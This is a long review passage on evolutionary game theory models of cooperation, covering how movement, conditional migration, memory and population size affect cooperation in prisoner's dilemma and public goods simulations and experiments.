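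They also tested two related games. In the snowdrift game, being exploited is better than mutual defection (T > R > S > P), so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Earlier work by Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli had found that a grid often lowers cooperation in this game compared with a well-mixed population. When the grid had empty sites and players could move, it often raised cooperation instead, except at high densities. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation has the highest payoff (R > T > P > S). With T = 0.9 and a mobility of 1, cooperation rose strongly and sometimes became universal at densities of 0.7 or more, but movement eliminated it on sparse grids.

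### Random movement on an open plane

Grids restrict movement artificially, because an agent can only move into an empty cell. In *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players*, 1,000 agents move across a continuous square with wrapped edges and can pass each other freely. Each round, every agent moves at the same constant speed in a new random direction. It then plays everyone within a distance of 1 and compares its total score with that of one randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the agent copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. This cycle is equivalent to playing, copying and then moving, so agents never carry a score to new neighbours.

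Movement at any speed ends with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, though the population can spend a long time at an intermediate level of cooperation first. Density affects which outcome it reaches. With T = 1.1 and a speed of 0.01, cooperation took over most often at densities of about 0.9 to 3 agents per unit of area, or roughly three to nine neighbours on average, since each agent's reach covers an area of π. In sparser populations, cooperators were too scattered to form clusters. In denser ones, each agent met so many others that its surroundings resembled a well-mixed population, and by a density of about 7, or 22 neighbours, cooperation never took over.

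At a density of 1.3 and T = 1.1, full cooperation became unreachable above a speed of about 0.05, which is low. At that speed, two agents that change direction at random each round typically shift relative to each other by 0.05 × √(2n) after n rounds. They take about 200 rounds to shift by 1, the distance at which they can play each other. At a speed of 0.01, they take about 5,000. So cooperation fails on this plane even while many pairs of agents stay near each other for dozens of rounds. The temptation T also has to be low, because cooperation disappears near T = 1.3 at any speed.

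Some cooperators survive in a population that doesn't move. Compared with that baseline, slow movement helps cooperation when the temptation to defect is small and harms it when the temptation is larger.

*Evolution of Cooperation among Mobile Agents* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2010) also reports a best speed above zero. In its model, 1,000 agents start in a 10 by 10 square and steer towards the average direction of their neighbours, as birds in a flock do. Each agent averages its payoffs and copies the best scorer within its reach. At T = 1.15 and a reach of 0.4, which gives about five neighbours at the start, cooperation was higher at every speed above zero than without movement, and highest at a speed of 0.01. With a reach of 0.1, which gives about 0.3 neighbours, movement only reduced cooperation. With a large reach, it made almost no difference.

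The peak has a different cause from the jump on the grid. Agents that align with their neighbours soon form flocks travelling in the same direction, and in a typical run no agent met a new one after about 500 rounds. Movement therefore changes who meets whom only early in the run. The peak lies between too little movement, which leaves the starting arrangement almost unchanged, and too much, which breaks up clusters before the flocks have settled.

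The same researchers had built a version in which each agent plays a fixed number of nearest neighbours. In that version, described in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma Game in Flocks* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2009), agents with nine neighbours cooperated more at speeds of 0.005 and 0.01, at every temptation tested, and less at speeds of 0.1 or more. Because the two flock models agree, the result is less likely to be an accident of how agents choose partners. But it still applies only to movement that stops mattering once partners have settled.

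### Paths and partners

Agents that move equally often can meet very different numbers of strangers. An agent that takes 100 steps in random directions ends up about 10 cells from where it started, while one that takes 100 steps in a straight line ends up 100 cells away and meets far more strangers on the way.

In *Movement patterns, social dynamics, and the evolution of cooperation*, Smaldino and Schank (2012) modeled agents that play a prisoner's dilemma and move at random. The agents' movement patterns range from highly exploratory to highly restricted, and cooperators and defectors can have different patterns. The researchers also varied how far offspring settle from their parents and how many agents can occupy one place. Movement patterns strongly affected whether cooperators succeeded, and the effect depended on the rules for offspring and crowding. To explain the differences, Smaldino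 and Schank counted how many interactions each agent had over its life and how many different partners it met. A single mobility value m does not capture these differences, so two models with the same m may give different results.

*Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices* (Miszczak, 2025) separates changing partners from changing place. It keeps every agent on its own cell but lets some, called roaming agents, change whom they play. The agents play a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Each member puts either one unit or nothing into a pot, and the group multiplies the pot by a factor r and shares it equally. In a group of five with r = 3.5, a contributor gets back only 0.7 of its own unit, but everyone receives 3.5 if all contribute. Conditions are better for cooperation when contributors take over at a lower r.

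When agents could choose partners only from the cells around them and none roamed, cooperation prevailed when r was above about 3.5 with four surrounding cells and 4.75 with eight. A 10% share of roaming agents barely changed the level of cooperation in Miszczak's main comparison, and a 40% share lowered it in some cases. When agents could choose partners from the whole population, a 10% share raised cooperation, while a 40% share left it lower than with no roaming agents. The best share depended on how many partners an agent could have and was about the same on grids of 16, 32 and 64 cells a side.

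The pattern resembles Vainstein and colleagues' finding, in that a little change helps cooperation and a lot hurts it. But the mechanism must differ, because these agents cannot invade a cluster by walking into it or escape a defector by leaving. This study is better evidence about mixing partners than about movement on a grid.

### Movement with births and deaths

In *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Epstein replaced copying with reproduction. His grid has 30 by 30 cells and wrapped edges. A run begins with 100 agents in random positions, each a cooperator or a defector for life. In each cycle, every agent moves to a random site within one cell of its current position and plays one random neighbour. The payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = −5 and S = −6, and they accumulate as wealth. An agent dies if its wealth falls below zero. If its wealth exceeds 10 and a neighbouring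 cell is free, it has a child there, which inherits its strategy and receives 6 units of its wealth.

With these numbers, a cooperator averages 11c − 6 per meeting and a defector 11c − 5, where c is the proportion of the agent's meetings that are with cooperators. To break even, a cooperator therefore needs about 55% of its meetings to be with other cooperators, and a defector needs about 45%. A newborn cooperator that meets one cooperator has 11 units and can reproduce, whereas two meetings with defectors kill a newborn of either type. Children start next to their parents, so cooperators end up surrounded by cooperating relatives, while a patch of defectors starves.

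Epstein ran the model 30 times and counted the agents after 500 cycles. On average there were 779 cooperators and 121 defectors, and every run had at least 752 cooperators. Cooperation survived when he limited lifespans to 100 cycles, and also when he then gave each child a 50% chance of having a different strategy from its parent.

The evidence that movement contributed is weak. The two averages add up to 900, the number of cells on the grid, so by then the population had filled almost every cell and hardly anyone could move. Epstein ran no version in which agents stayed put. He did run one in which agents met partners drawn at random from the whole population, and defectors took over. That supports the idea that local meetings matter, and the clusters seem to come more from children settling beside their parents than from movement.

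Lowering R to 1 produced a cycle. Cooperators spread, and defectors then displaced them from the edges inward. Once the defectors were left mainly with one another, they died off, which made room for cooperators to return. Some runs ended with only cooperators, some with both types, and some with neither, because defectors cannot survive without cooperators to exploit.

The result also depends on agents dying when they become too poor. When Epstein added 6 to every payoff, so that no meeting reduced an agent's wealth, defectors took over. Subtracting 6 units from every agent's wealth each cycle would restore the original situation, and he conjectured that cooperation gains an advantage as conditions get harsher. *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run* (Schank and McElreath, 2013) later studied that idea in a spatial model, varying both the cost of living and the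 cost of cooperating with a defector.

### Clusters without reciprocity

A critic can accept all these results but deny that they show much about repeated games, because none of these agents remembers anything about its partners. Epstein describes his own model as repeated play without memory.

The objection is correct about the mechanism. Cooperators succeed here because of where they are and whom others copy. If cooperation depended on the threat of punishment, it should weaken when partners separate too often for the threat to work. But in Vainstein and colleagues' move-then-copy version, cooperators take over at a density of 0.24 when mobility is high enough. At that density, an agent standing next to its only neighbour has three other directions it could move in, each empty 76% of the time, so with a mobility of 1 it leaves in about 57% of rounds. With these payoffs, Grim players could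 deter a permanent defector only if partners separated in no more than roughly 47% of rounds, assuming former partners never met again.

Cooperators also do not need to recognise one another to sort into groups. In *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, groups form and split as individuals move, and cooperation evolves although individuals know nothing about one another's traits and never adjust their behaviour to a partner's. This fits simple organisms well. Vainstein and colleagues suggest yeast as a possible example. Some yeast cells use resources to make invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, while others consume the sugar without making the enzyme. When they wrote, it was not known whether the cells' drifting helps the producers.

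The models therefore answer only part of the case against movement. They show that clusters of cooperators can survive some random movement and sometimes benefit from it. They do not show that a reciprocator can still deter a partner from defecting when that partner may be gone next round. They also give no agent a reason to cooperate, since an agent's intention to cooperate never changes in response to how others treat it.

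Adding memory could make clusters harder to invade but also slower to spread. With P = S = 0, a Grim player beside a permanent defector earns the same as a memoryless cooperator would, while the defector earns 1.4 once and then nothing. That makes the border easier to hold. But clusters grow by converting the defectors next to them, and a Grim player never cooperates again with a neighbour that has defected against it. If a defector copies its Grim neighbour, the neighbour still remembers the earlier defection and keeps defecting, so the two earn nothing from each other, where two memoryless cooperators would earn 1 each. This could slow the spread of Grim players unless a change of strategy erases the record.

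## The case that movement helps when agents leave bad neighbours

Random movement separates good partners as readily as bad ones. Under conditional movement, agents leave only when they are doing badly, so two cooperators can stay together while a defector keeps losing the neighbours it exploits. Grim's threat depends on the chance of another meeting, which then stays high between cooperators and falls for other pairs. Majeski and colleagues tested this idea on agents that remember their partners by running the same repeated game with and without movement.

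### A world where bad neighbours cost energy

In their game, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and −1 for mutual defection. An agent that exploits a cooperator gains 3, and its victim loses 3. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. As with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Grim deters a permanent defector when δ is at least one half. But the negative payoffs give agents a reason to leave bad neighbours. Two neighbouring defectors each lose 1 a round, while an agent with no neighbours loses nothing from the game. Under the standard payoffs, a neighbour is never worse than an empty cell.

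Each agent added to the 20 by 20 grid raises the energy that every agent uses to live by 0.04 units a round. A hundred agents therefore add 4 units, as much as a cooperator earns from four cooperating neighbours. The grid can support only a limited population, and the agents with the worst neighbours run out of energy first. Agents also die of old age, with a risk that begins after 2,048 rounds and grows until death is certain at 6,144.

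When a newborn agent's strategy mutates, each of its four probabilities shifts by up to 0.1 in either direction. These probabilities then stay fixed for life. An agent's intent towards a given partner still varies from round to round, but the population becomes more cooperative only if agents with cooperative strategies have more children.

All 60 founders have the strategy (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Half of them cooperate on first meeting a new partner and half defect. In the runs with movement, an agent that has just earned nothing or made a loss has an average chance of about 1% of moving, either to an adjacent empty cell (local movement) or to any empty cell (global movement).

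### Reaching cooperation and keeping it

Majeski and colleagues ran each version 30 times, for two million rounds each.

| | No movement | Local movement | Global movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rose above 95% and stayed there | 11 | 24 | 24 |
| Cooperation rose above 95% but later crashed | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperation never took hold | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Movement made little difference to whether cooperation appeared, but it made cooperation more likely to last. Cooperation appeared in 24 of the 30 runs without movement, 27 with local movement and 24 with global movement. More than half of the immobile populations that became cooperative later crashed, compared with 3 of the 51 mobile ones. Local and global movement each produced stable cooperation in 24 runs, although Majeski and colleagues had expected local movement to work better because an agent that takes one step can keep some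 of its old partners. Cooperation appeared in three more runs with local movement than with global, and crashed in three more, but these differences are too small to separate the two.

The advantage of movement held up in 160 further runs with varied payoffs, lifespans, mutation and energy needed to reproduce. Cooperation was stable in 83% of the runs with movement and 39% of those without. The gap was narrower when mutations were rarer, with 80% stable with movement and 60% without.

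Cooperation never took hold when Majeski and colleagues gave agents with a non-positive payoff an average 10% chance of moving instead of 1%, whether movement was local or global.

### From stingy to generous

All 90 runs began with a rapid fall to near-universal defection. The founders cooperate at random, so nobody punishes a defector, and every cooperative move reduces the player's payoff by 2 units. Cooperation returned in 75 runs, usually after a long time, and Grim-like strategies led the recovery in all of them.

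The first cooperative groups consisted of stingy agents, with strategies such as (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). When two of them play a long game, each cooperates in fewer than 6% of rounds, so they earn little more from each other than two defectors do. But they also give defectors very little. A permanent defector beside one of them receives 4 units in about one round in twenty and loses 1 in every round, an average of −0.8 per round.

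Two agents with the same strategy who cooperate in a fraction c of rounds each average a payoff of 2c − 1 per round. They gain energy only if they cooperate more than half the time, so the stingy strategy has to change before a network can grow. In the simulations, the strategy's first number rose towards 1 and the other three rose to between 0 and 0.3.

Both changes matter. Two agents with (0.99, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) cooperate only about 15% of the time because, after a lapse, they take about 400 rounds on average to cooperate together again. Two agents with (0.99, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) take about 25 rounds, so they cooperate 73% of the time and average 0.46 a round, which is enough to build up energy. A permanent defector beside one of these more generous agents still averages −0.2 a round.

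Once strategies reach this point, cooperation can spread fast. In one run with local movement, small groups of Grim-like agents had formed by round 306,202 and had grown into much larger networks about 2,300 rounds later.

The shape of a large network protects it from permanent defectors. Defectors who reach the edge may drive some agents there to move, but the defectors also lose energy and soon leave. Agents in the interior have only cooperating neighbours, so they keep gaining energy and reproduce faster than anyone else.

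Once the defectors are gone, Grim-like strategies often lose their majority. Strategies resembling tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and a more forgiving version of Grim are about equally likely to replace them. All of these almost always cooperate after mutual cooperation, which is nearly the only outcome in a cooperative network.

Cooperation can also collapse this way. The second number, the chance of cooperating after being exploited, hardly affects an agent's payoff when nobody exploits it, so it can drift upwards. Majeski and colleagues found that collapses typically followed when its average rose above 0.8. Above roughly that level, defectors can sustain themselves by exploiting their neighbours. For example, a permanent defector beside an agent with (0.99, 0.85, 0.10, 0.07) meets with cooperation in about 32% of rounds and has an average payoff of 0.27. It would break even at 25%,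 which corresponds to a second number of 0.79 when the last number is 0.07. The decline to near-total defection took up to 100,000 rounds.

Movement probably limits the damage from the drift rather than preventing it, since the strategies that came to dominate were similar with and without movement. An over-generous agent beside a permanent defector loses about 1.6 units a round, and if it cannot move, it keeps feeding the defector until one of them dies. Movement also helps newborns. On a grid that is a quarter full, a child in a random cell has no neighbours about a third of the time. If it can move, it can look for neighbours instead of waiting for another agent to be born next to it.

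Deterrence alone does not explain why a 10% chance of moving is too much, because two agents who each leave with probability 0.1 still meet again with probability 0.81, well above the one-half threshold. Pairs of stingy agents lose energy in most rounds, so the rule nearly always lets them leave. They stay together for about 50 rounds on average when the chance of moving is 1%, but only about five when it is 10%, which gives them little time to recover from a lapse. Moving also depends on an agent's total payoff, not on which neighbour defected, so an agent with one cooperating and one defecting partner totals zero and may leave both.

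### Walking away without a memory

In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis (2015) reviews her work on Walk Away, a rule she introduced in 2004. An agent using this rule always cooperates, stays with a partner that cooperates, and leaves one that defects. It needs to know only what happened in the current round. In her simulations, Walk Away outperformed every other strategy she included, among them tit-for-tat and permanent defection. Aktipis writes in *How to Walk Away* that it also needed fewer initial cooperators than tit-for-tat to take over a population of defectors.

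Under this rule, the earlier inequality for rovers applies to every defector, because a defector's victims leave even if it stays. With the standard payoffs and free movement, a defector does better than a settled cooperator only if it takes less than two-thirds of a round, on average, to find its next victim.

Cooperators also have to search, but only until they find one another. Suppose one stranger in ten cooperates and each search takes three rounds. A Walk Away cooperator meets nine defectors on average before its first cooperator, so it goes 36 rounds without any payoff. After that it earns 3 a round. Two defectors who stay together each earn 1 a round, so the cooperator overtakes them after about 18 rounds with that partner.

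Aktipis later extended the rule to groups playing a public goods game. Each agent leaves its group when the share of cooperators falls below the agent's own threshold, then wanders until it finds another group. Cooperators did better than defectors in most of the conditions she tried, as long as they left groups where more than half the members defected.

Researchers dispute how much of this success is due to the rule itself. In the 2004 model, two agents in the same cell form a pair and play only each other, so no other agent can exploit them while they are together. In *Follow Flee*, Gibbons, O'Riordan and Griffith allowed only one agent per cell and had each agent play all its neighbours, up to eight. They put 100 agents on a 25 by 25 grid with the standard payoffs, half using Walk Away and half moving randomly. Cooperators won only 28 of 100 runs, whereas Aktipis had reported a 100% win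 rate against a similar random rule.

On an ordinary grid, Walk Away has the same problem as Majeski and colleagues' rule, because an agent that leaves a defector also leaves any cooperators beside it. Gibbons and colleagues' alternative, Follow Flee, has agents move next to a neighbouring cooperator and away from nearby defectors. When Follow Flee replaced Walk Away, cooperators won 97% of runs. Leaving defectors was therefore a weak protection on this grid, and most of the benefit came from agents also staying near cooperators.

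### Moving towards higher payoffs

Helbing and Yu (2009), in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, gave agents more foresight. An agent first works out what it would earn in each empty cell within M steps in any direction, and moves to the best one if it would earn more there than where it is. It then plays its four neighbours and copies the strategy of the highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. The agents have no memory, and cooperators and defectors follow the same rule.

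The main tests used T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0 on a half-empty 49 by 49 grid. This is a milder dilemma than Majeski and colleagues', because the gain from betraying a cooperator (T − R) is a third of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection (R − P). In their game the two are equal.

Helbing and Yu tested whether cooperation could survive random disturbance. In one test, each agent had a 5% chance at each update of having its strategy reset, to defection 19 times out of 20. Agents that could copy but not move ended up almost all defecting. When they could also move up to five steps, cooperative clusters formed and kept rearranging themselves. Cooperative clusters also formed when the researchers moved 5% of agents to random cells in each round, with or without the strategy resets. *Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents* (2009) reports that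 cooperation also stayed high when noise turned cooperators into defectors and defectors into cooperators.

Helbing and Yu's hardest test began with only defectors and combined both disturbances. In each round, resets turned a defector into a cooperator with probability 0.0025 and a cooperator into a defector with probability nearly 0.05. In a population of 481, that creates about one new cooperator a round, and most of them soon disappear. In the run they describe in detail, defection prevailed for almost 20,000 rounds. Then a few cooperators appeared next to one another by chance, and soon most of the population was cooperating.

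All 50 runs eventually reached a high level of cooperation, though the time they took varied widely. Stronger noise shortened that time because new cooperators appeared more often. When the chance of a disturbance was 10% or 20%, runs often reached high cooperation within 200 rounds. Without movement, noise and copying never produced an outbreak of cooperation.

With T = 1.3 and R = 1, Helbing and Yu found the gains mainly where S was within 0.4 of P, so that being exploited was not much worse than mutual defection.

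### Defectors want good neighbours too

One objection is that defectors, too, do best next to cooperators. If agents can look for good neighbourhoods, defectors will look for clusters of cooperators, and a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 5.2 under Helbing and Yu's payoffs.

They tested this by placing one defector in the middle of a disc of cooperators. Without movement, defection spread through the whole disc. With movement, it spread at first, but cooperators with empty cells in range moved away, and the disc split into several smaller clusters. The defectors ended up on the edges of these clusters, where many of them copied cooperators who had more neighbours and higher scores.

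Helbing and Yu explain the asymmetry by adding up what both members of a pair earn. Two cooperators earn 2R = 2 together, while a defector and a cooperator earn T + S = 1.3. Two cooperators both have reason to stay, but a cooperator beside a defector gains nothing from it and moves as soon as it finds a better site, so the defector has to keep following.

This reply works less well when defectors can travel far. Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, compared agents that move one step with agents that can jump to any empty cell. Cooperation won under a wider range of conditions with single steps. Long jumps helped cooperators find each other, but they also let defectors land inside clusters of cooperators and break them up. Still, jumping agents cooperated under a much wider range of conditions than agents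 that could not move.

Some models avoid the objection by giving cooperators and defectors different movement rules. In Kroumi (2025), *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, cooperators migrate more often when defectors surround them, while defectors migrate at a constant rate. This helps cooperation, but it is little evidence of what happens when defectors search for victims. Helbing and Yu's result is stronger evidence because both cooperators and defectors search in their model.

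### How much a mover needs to know

Helbing and Yu's agents examine every empty cell in range, or about 60 cells on a half-empty grid when M = 5. Few animals or people could do that before each move. Buesser, Tomassini and Antonioni (2013), in *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games*, therefore limited the number of cells an agent could test. They used 1,000 agents on a half-empty grid, each playing up to eight neighbours, and averaged the results over a wide range of payoffs with R = 1 and P = 0.

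When agents copied the best scorer and could look only at adjacent cells, cooperation across the prisoner's dilemmas averaged 41% with one test per move and 33% with 20. Extra tests did not increase cooperation, and beyond about four they did not make populations settle faster. Averaged over the full range of games, most agents still defected. When each agent played 28 or 80 others instead of eight, most of the gain from movement disappeared.

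The result also depended on how agents copy. Under the probabilistic copying rule described earlier, with K at 1 or below, nearly everyone in the prisoner's dilemmas defected despite being able to move. With K = 100, almost everyone cooperated. At that level of noise, an agent copies a neighbour whose payoff is 1 unit higher 50.25% of the time, so payoffs barely influence copying and the outcome depends almost entirely on movement. Cooperators gather because they earn more together, and defectors follow them. At the edge of a cluster, both defectors and cooperators then have mostly cooperators to copy.

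Wu and colleagues dropped the test. In each round of their model, the program picks two neighbours to play. If only one cooperates, it moves to a random empty cell nearby without knowing who its new neighbours will be. If both defect, one of them moves. Cooperation still did much better than in a population that could not move, as long as agents played often enough between strategy updates. When they played rarely, defectors converted the scattered cooperators before clusters could form. Under very strong selection, where agents always copy a higher-scoring neighbour, cooperation also needed a low cost of cooperating. Some cooperators moved back and forth between two bad neighbourhoods.

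Agents can also decide whether to move based on how others have behaved. In Cong, Wu and colleagues (2012), *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration*, agents earn reputation scores by cooperating and tend to leave neighbourhoods where scores are low. This helped cooperation when the population was fairly dense and the temptation to defect was not very large.

### What it costs to leave

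Leaving takes time, and a new partner may be worse than the old one. Premo and Brown (2019) found that Walk Away cooperators did worse in sparser populations and when agents made more mistakes. Cooperators that never left regularly beat them in head-to-head competition. With the standard payoffs, a forgiving cooperator loses 3 units once when a good partner defects by mistake, while one that leaves loses another 3 for every round it spends searching. Walk Away therefore works best when a defection reliably signals a bad partner and a replacement is nearby.

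But searching for partners also lowers defectors' payoffs, and defectors have to search more often. A cooperator can stop once it finds a good partner, while a defector must search again each time a victim leaves. Aktipis points out that in both her model and Enquist and Leimar's, defectors did better than cooperators only when the loss from searching was small. She attributes the two models' opposite conclusions about mobility partly to how partnerships end. Enquist and Leimar's pairs split up after a fixed maximum time even if both partners cooperated, whereas hers could stay together.

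In *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2022), agents play a public goods game with their neighbours on a 400 by 400 grid. Some never move. Others lose 0.08 from their payoff for watching their neighbourhood, and leave it when fewer than half of their neighbours cooperate. Either kind can cooperate or defect, and agents can copy any of the four resulting strategies.

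The charge for moving hurt defectors more than cooperators. Mobile defectors survived only on crowded grids where cooperation was fairly profitable. Elsewhere they either ran into compact groups of cooperators and copied them, or lost to immobile defectors, who didn't pay the charge. Mobile cooperators survived under a wide range of conditions, especially on sparse grids. Immobile populations on sparse grids break up into isolated groups, and luck largely decides which strategy wins in each. Movement linked these groups and raised cooperation well above the roughly 50% that immobile populations reached.

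At a density of about 0.65, the same movement reduced cooperation when the return on the public good was low. An immobile population at that density is just connected enough for successful cooperation to spread across the whole grid. Moving agents clustered together, which raised the probability that two adjacent cells were both occupied from 0.42 to 0.60 and risked breaking those connections.

### When good places do not need good neighbours

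In all these models, an agent can improve its payoff by moving only if it finds cooperators. *Evolution of cooperation among migrating resource-oriented agents under environmental variability* (Inaba and Akiyama, 2025) adds one or two sources of resources to the grid, and cells near a source are richer whoever the neighbours are. Agents play memoryless cooperation or defection with up to eight neighbours, and the model converts each agent's total payoff into a fitness between 0 and 1.

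Every cell has a threshold, which is close to 0 near a source and up to 1 far away. An agent whose fitness is below its cell's threshold copies its most successful neighbour and may move. An agent that earns nothing has a fitness of about 0.02, which is enough only in the richest cells. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours and no others has a fitness of 0.5, and one with eight has 0.98. Cooperation therefore helps agents in poor areas, while agents in the richest areas can meet their thresholds without it.

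The main runs started with 1,000 defectors on a 400 by 200 grid with two sources. When the sources stayed still, cooperation did not take over, no matter how mobile the agents were. Defectors settled in the rich band between the sources, where they had no reason to move or copy anyone, and formed a fixed wall around it.

When each source had a 10% chance per round of shifting by one cell, the rich band moved away from the defectors, who then had to move or change strategy. Small groups of cooperators took their place. This happened only if dissatisfied agents moved with a probability of at least about 0.2. Less mobile agents could not keep up with the shifting sources, and neither kind of group lasted. Faster shifts brought no further gain.

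Cooperation also depended on how agents chose their destination. It was highest when they headed for the richest neighbouring cell on about one move in ten and moved randomly otherwise. When agents aimed for rich cells more than a fifth of the time, they got in each other's way and cooperation fell.

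## Whether a larger population weakens cooperation or steadies it

Some theorists argue that a larger population weakens cooperation because agents seldom meet the same partner twice. Others argue that it steadies cooperation because cooperation can start in more places and is less likely to die out by chance. Much of this work does not model a grid, where the effect of population size depends heavily on whether agents move.

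### Meeting the same partner again

In a well-mixed population of N agents who pair up at random each round, an agent has a 1/(N − 1) chance of meeting a given earlier partner again in the next round. That is 11% with 10 agents, 1% with 100 and 0.1% with 1,000.

Grim remembers its partners, so it can punish a defector even after a long wait, provided the wait ends before play does. Suppose play continues after each round with probability w. Two agents who have just met will meet again with probability

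δ = w / (w + (N − 1)(1 − w)).

With the standard payoffs, the one-half condition then holds when the expected length of play, 1/(1 − w), is at least N rounds. The expected length must therefore be at least 10 rounds for 10 agents and at least 10,000 rounds for 10,000 agents. Each agent must also recognise and remember up to N − 1 others.

Players who can't recognise anyone can still punish defection through the "contagious" strategy that the economist Michihiro Kandori analysed in 1992. Under this strategy, a player who suffers one defection defects against everyone from then on. The number of defectors can double each round, so a single defection can spread to 10 players in about four rounds and to 1,000 in about ten. A large population therefore delays the punishment only slightly. But a single mistaken defection spreads the same way and ends cooperation for everyone.

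The best-known argument that size weakens cooperation comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 paper, *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*. They extended reciprocity from pairs to groups whose members all play one shared game, and found that the conditions under which it can evolve become very restrictive as groups grow. A reciprocator in a group can't punish one defector without also punishing the cooperators. If it cooperates only when everyone else does, it needs a group with no defectors. When half the population reciprocates and groups form at random, the chance that a reciprocator's group contains only reciprocators is 50% for a pair, but only 0.4% for a group of nine. If it tolerates a few defectors instead, those defectors benefit from cooperation without contributing.

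*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) separates this problem from changes in incentives. In its experiment, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Payoffs were the same at every group size when everyone cooperated, everyone defected, one player defected alone, or one player cooperated alone, so the least patience Grim needs to deter a defector was also the same. Each game lasted 60 seconds on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment.

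The cooperation rate fell steadily with group size, from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, while larger groups did not. Groups of four or more lost almost all of their cooperation within the first minute of a game.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. Starting with Grim leads to lasting cooperation only if every other player also starts with it. In the mildest of their three games, Grim beats permanent defection if a player believes that each other player will choose Grim with at least the following probability:

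| Players in the group | Belief needed about each other player |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 28% |
| 9 | 45% |

Not all earlier experiments with public goods games found that larger groups cooperate less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite one by Diederich and colleagues in which contributions rose with size in groups of 10, 40 and 100. In such games, incentives usually change with group size because each contribution can benefit more people.

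The 2025 result is strong evidence about the effect of the number of players who share one game, but it provides little evidence about the effect of population size, because a grid agent with eight neighbours has eight whether the grid holds a thousand agents or a million.

### Bad luck in small populations

The opposing view is that a larger population is less likely to lose cooperation by chance. If each agent cooperates independently with probability 0.3, ten agents all defect at the same moment about 3% of the time, while for 100 agents the probability is below one in a thousand trillion. If strategies spread only by copying, cooperation cannot return after such a moment because no cooperator is left to copy.

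*The prisoners dilemma on a stochastic non-growth network evolution model* (2007) reports that chance fluctuations in small systems can destroy the coexistence of cooperators and defectors. In populations of 100, giving each newborn a 1% chance of taking the opposite strategy from its parent reduced this effect. Eriksson and Lindgren's *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics* studied a prisoner's dilemma with many players per game and found that randomness in who reproduces had a strong effect even with 10,000 agents.

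Luck can also help cooperators. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues asked how often a single tit-for-tat player takes over a well-mixed population of permanent defectors. At each step of their model, one agent reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen agent. If payoffs had no effect on fitness, any one agent's descendants would take over a population of N agents with probability 1/N. Selection favours the takeover if its probability is higher than that.

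Their formula gives the following results for the standard payoffs, with ten rounds per pair and fitness equal to 0.9 plus a tenth of the agent's average payoff per opponent:

| Population | Chance that one tit-for-tat player takes over | Chance if payoffs had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 2 billion | 0.01% |

Selection helps the reciprocator most at intermediate population sizes. In a very small population, the agent that the reciprocator helps is a large part of its competition. With three agents and the same settings, the reciprocator's chance of taking over the population is slightly below the one third it would have without selection, so selection works against it.

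The obstacle in a very large population is that reciprocators outscore defectors only after passing a threshold, which is one agent in 17 when each pair plays ten rounds. Chance can raise their number from one to the roughly 6 needed in a population of 100, or the 59 needed in 1,000. In a population of 10,000 they need 588, and selection favors defectors until reciprocators reach that number.

Nowak and colleagues also derived a simple rule for cases where payoffs only weakly affect reproduction. In a large population, selection favours the takeover if the threshold is below one third, which requires more than three rounds per pair with the standard payoffs. A population of four needs more than 6.75 rounds and a population of three more than 10.5, so by this measure pairs must play longer in small populations than in large ones.

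### Learners in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000

Population size affects the luck of agents that learn, as well as those that copy or reproduce. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies agents that adjust their own strategies to earn more. The model has no grid or movement. Because every agent plays an infinitely repeated game with every other agent, enlarging the population does not make any pair meet less often. This separates the effect of population size from the problem of meeting strangers.

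Each agent's strategy has two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after its partner defected. Cooperating costs the agent c and gives its partner b. After each stage, every agent shifts p and q in the direction that would most increase its average payoff against the whole population, and its learning rate sets how far they shift.

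An agent gains by cooperating more often only with partners whose p − q exceeds c/b. Each additional cooperative act lowers the agent's payoff by c, but it makes the partner more likely to cooperate in return by p − q, which raises the agent's expected payoff by b(p − q). With less responsive partners, the agent does better by cooperating less.

All the populations began with strategies spread evenly over the possible values. At first agents stopped forgiving, and q fell to almost zero throughout the population. The outcome then depended on how many agents still had a high p. When all agents learned at the same speed, too few did, and the population ended in permanent defection. When speeds varied enough, slow learners kept their high p through the collapse, which made it profitable for others to reciprocate. These populations ended close to generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns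 cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. When c is half of b, it forgives about half the time.

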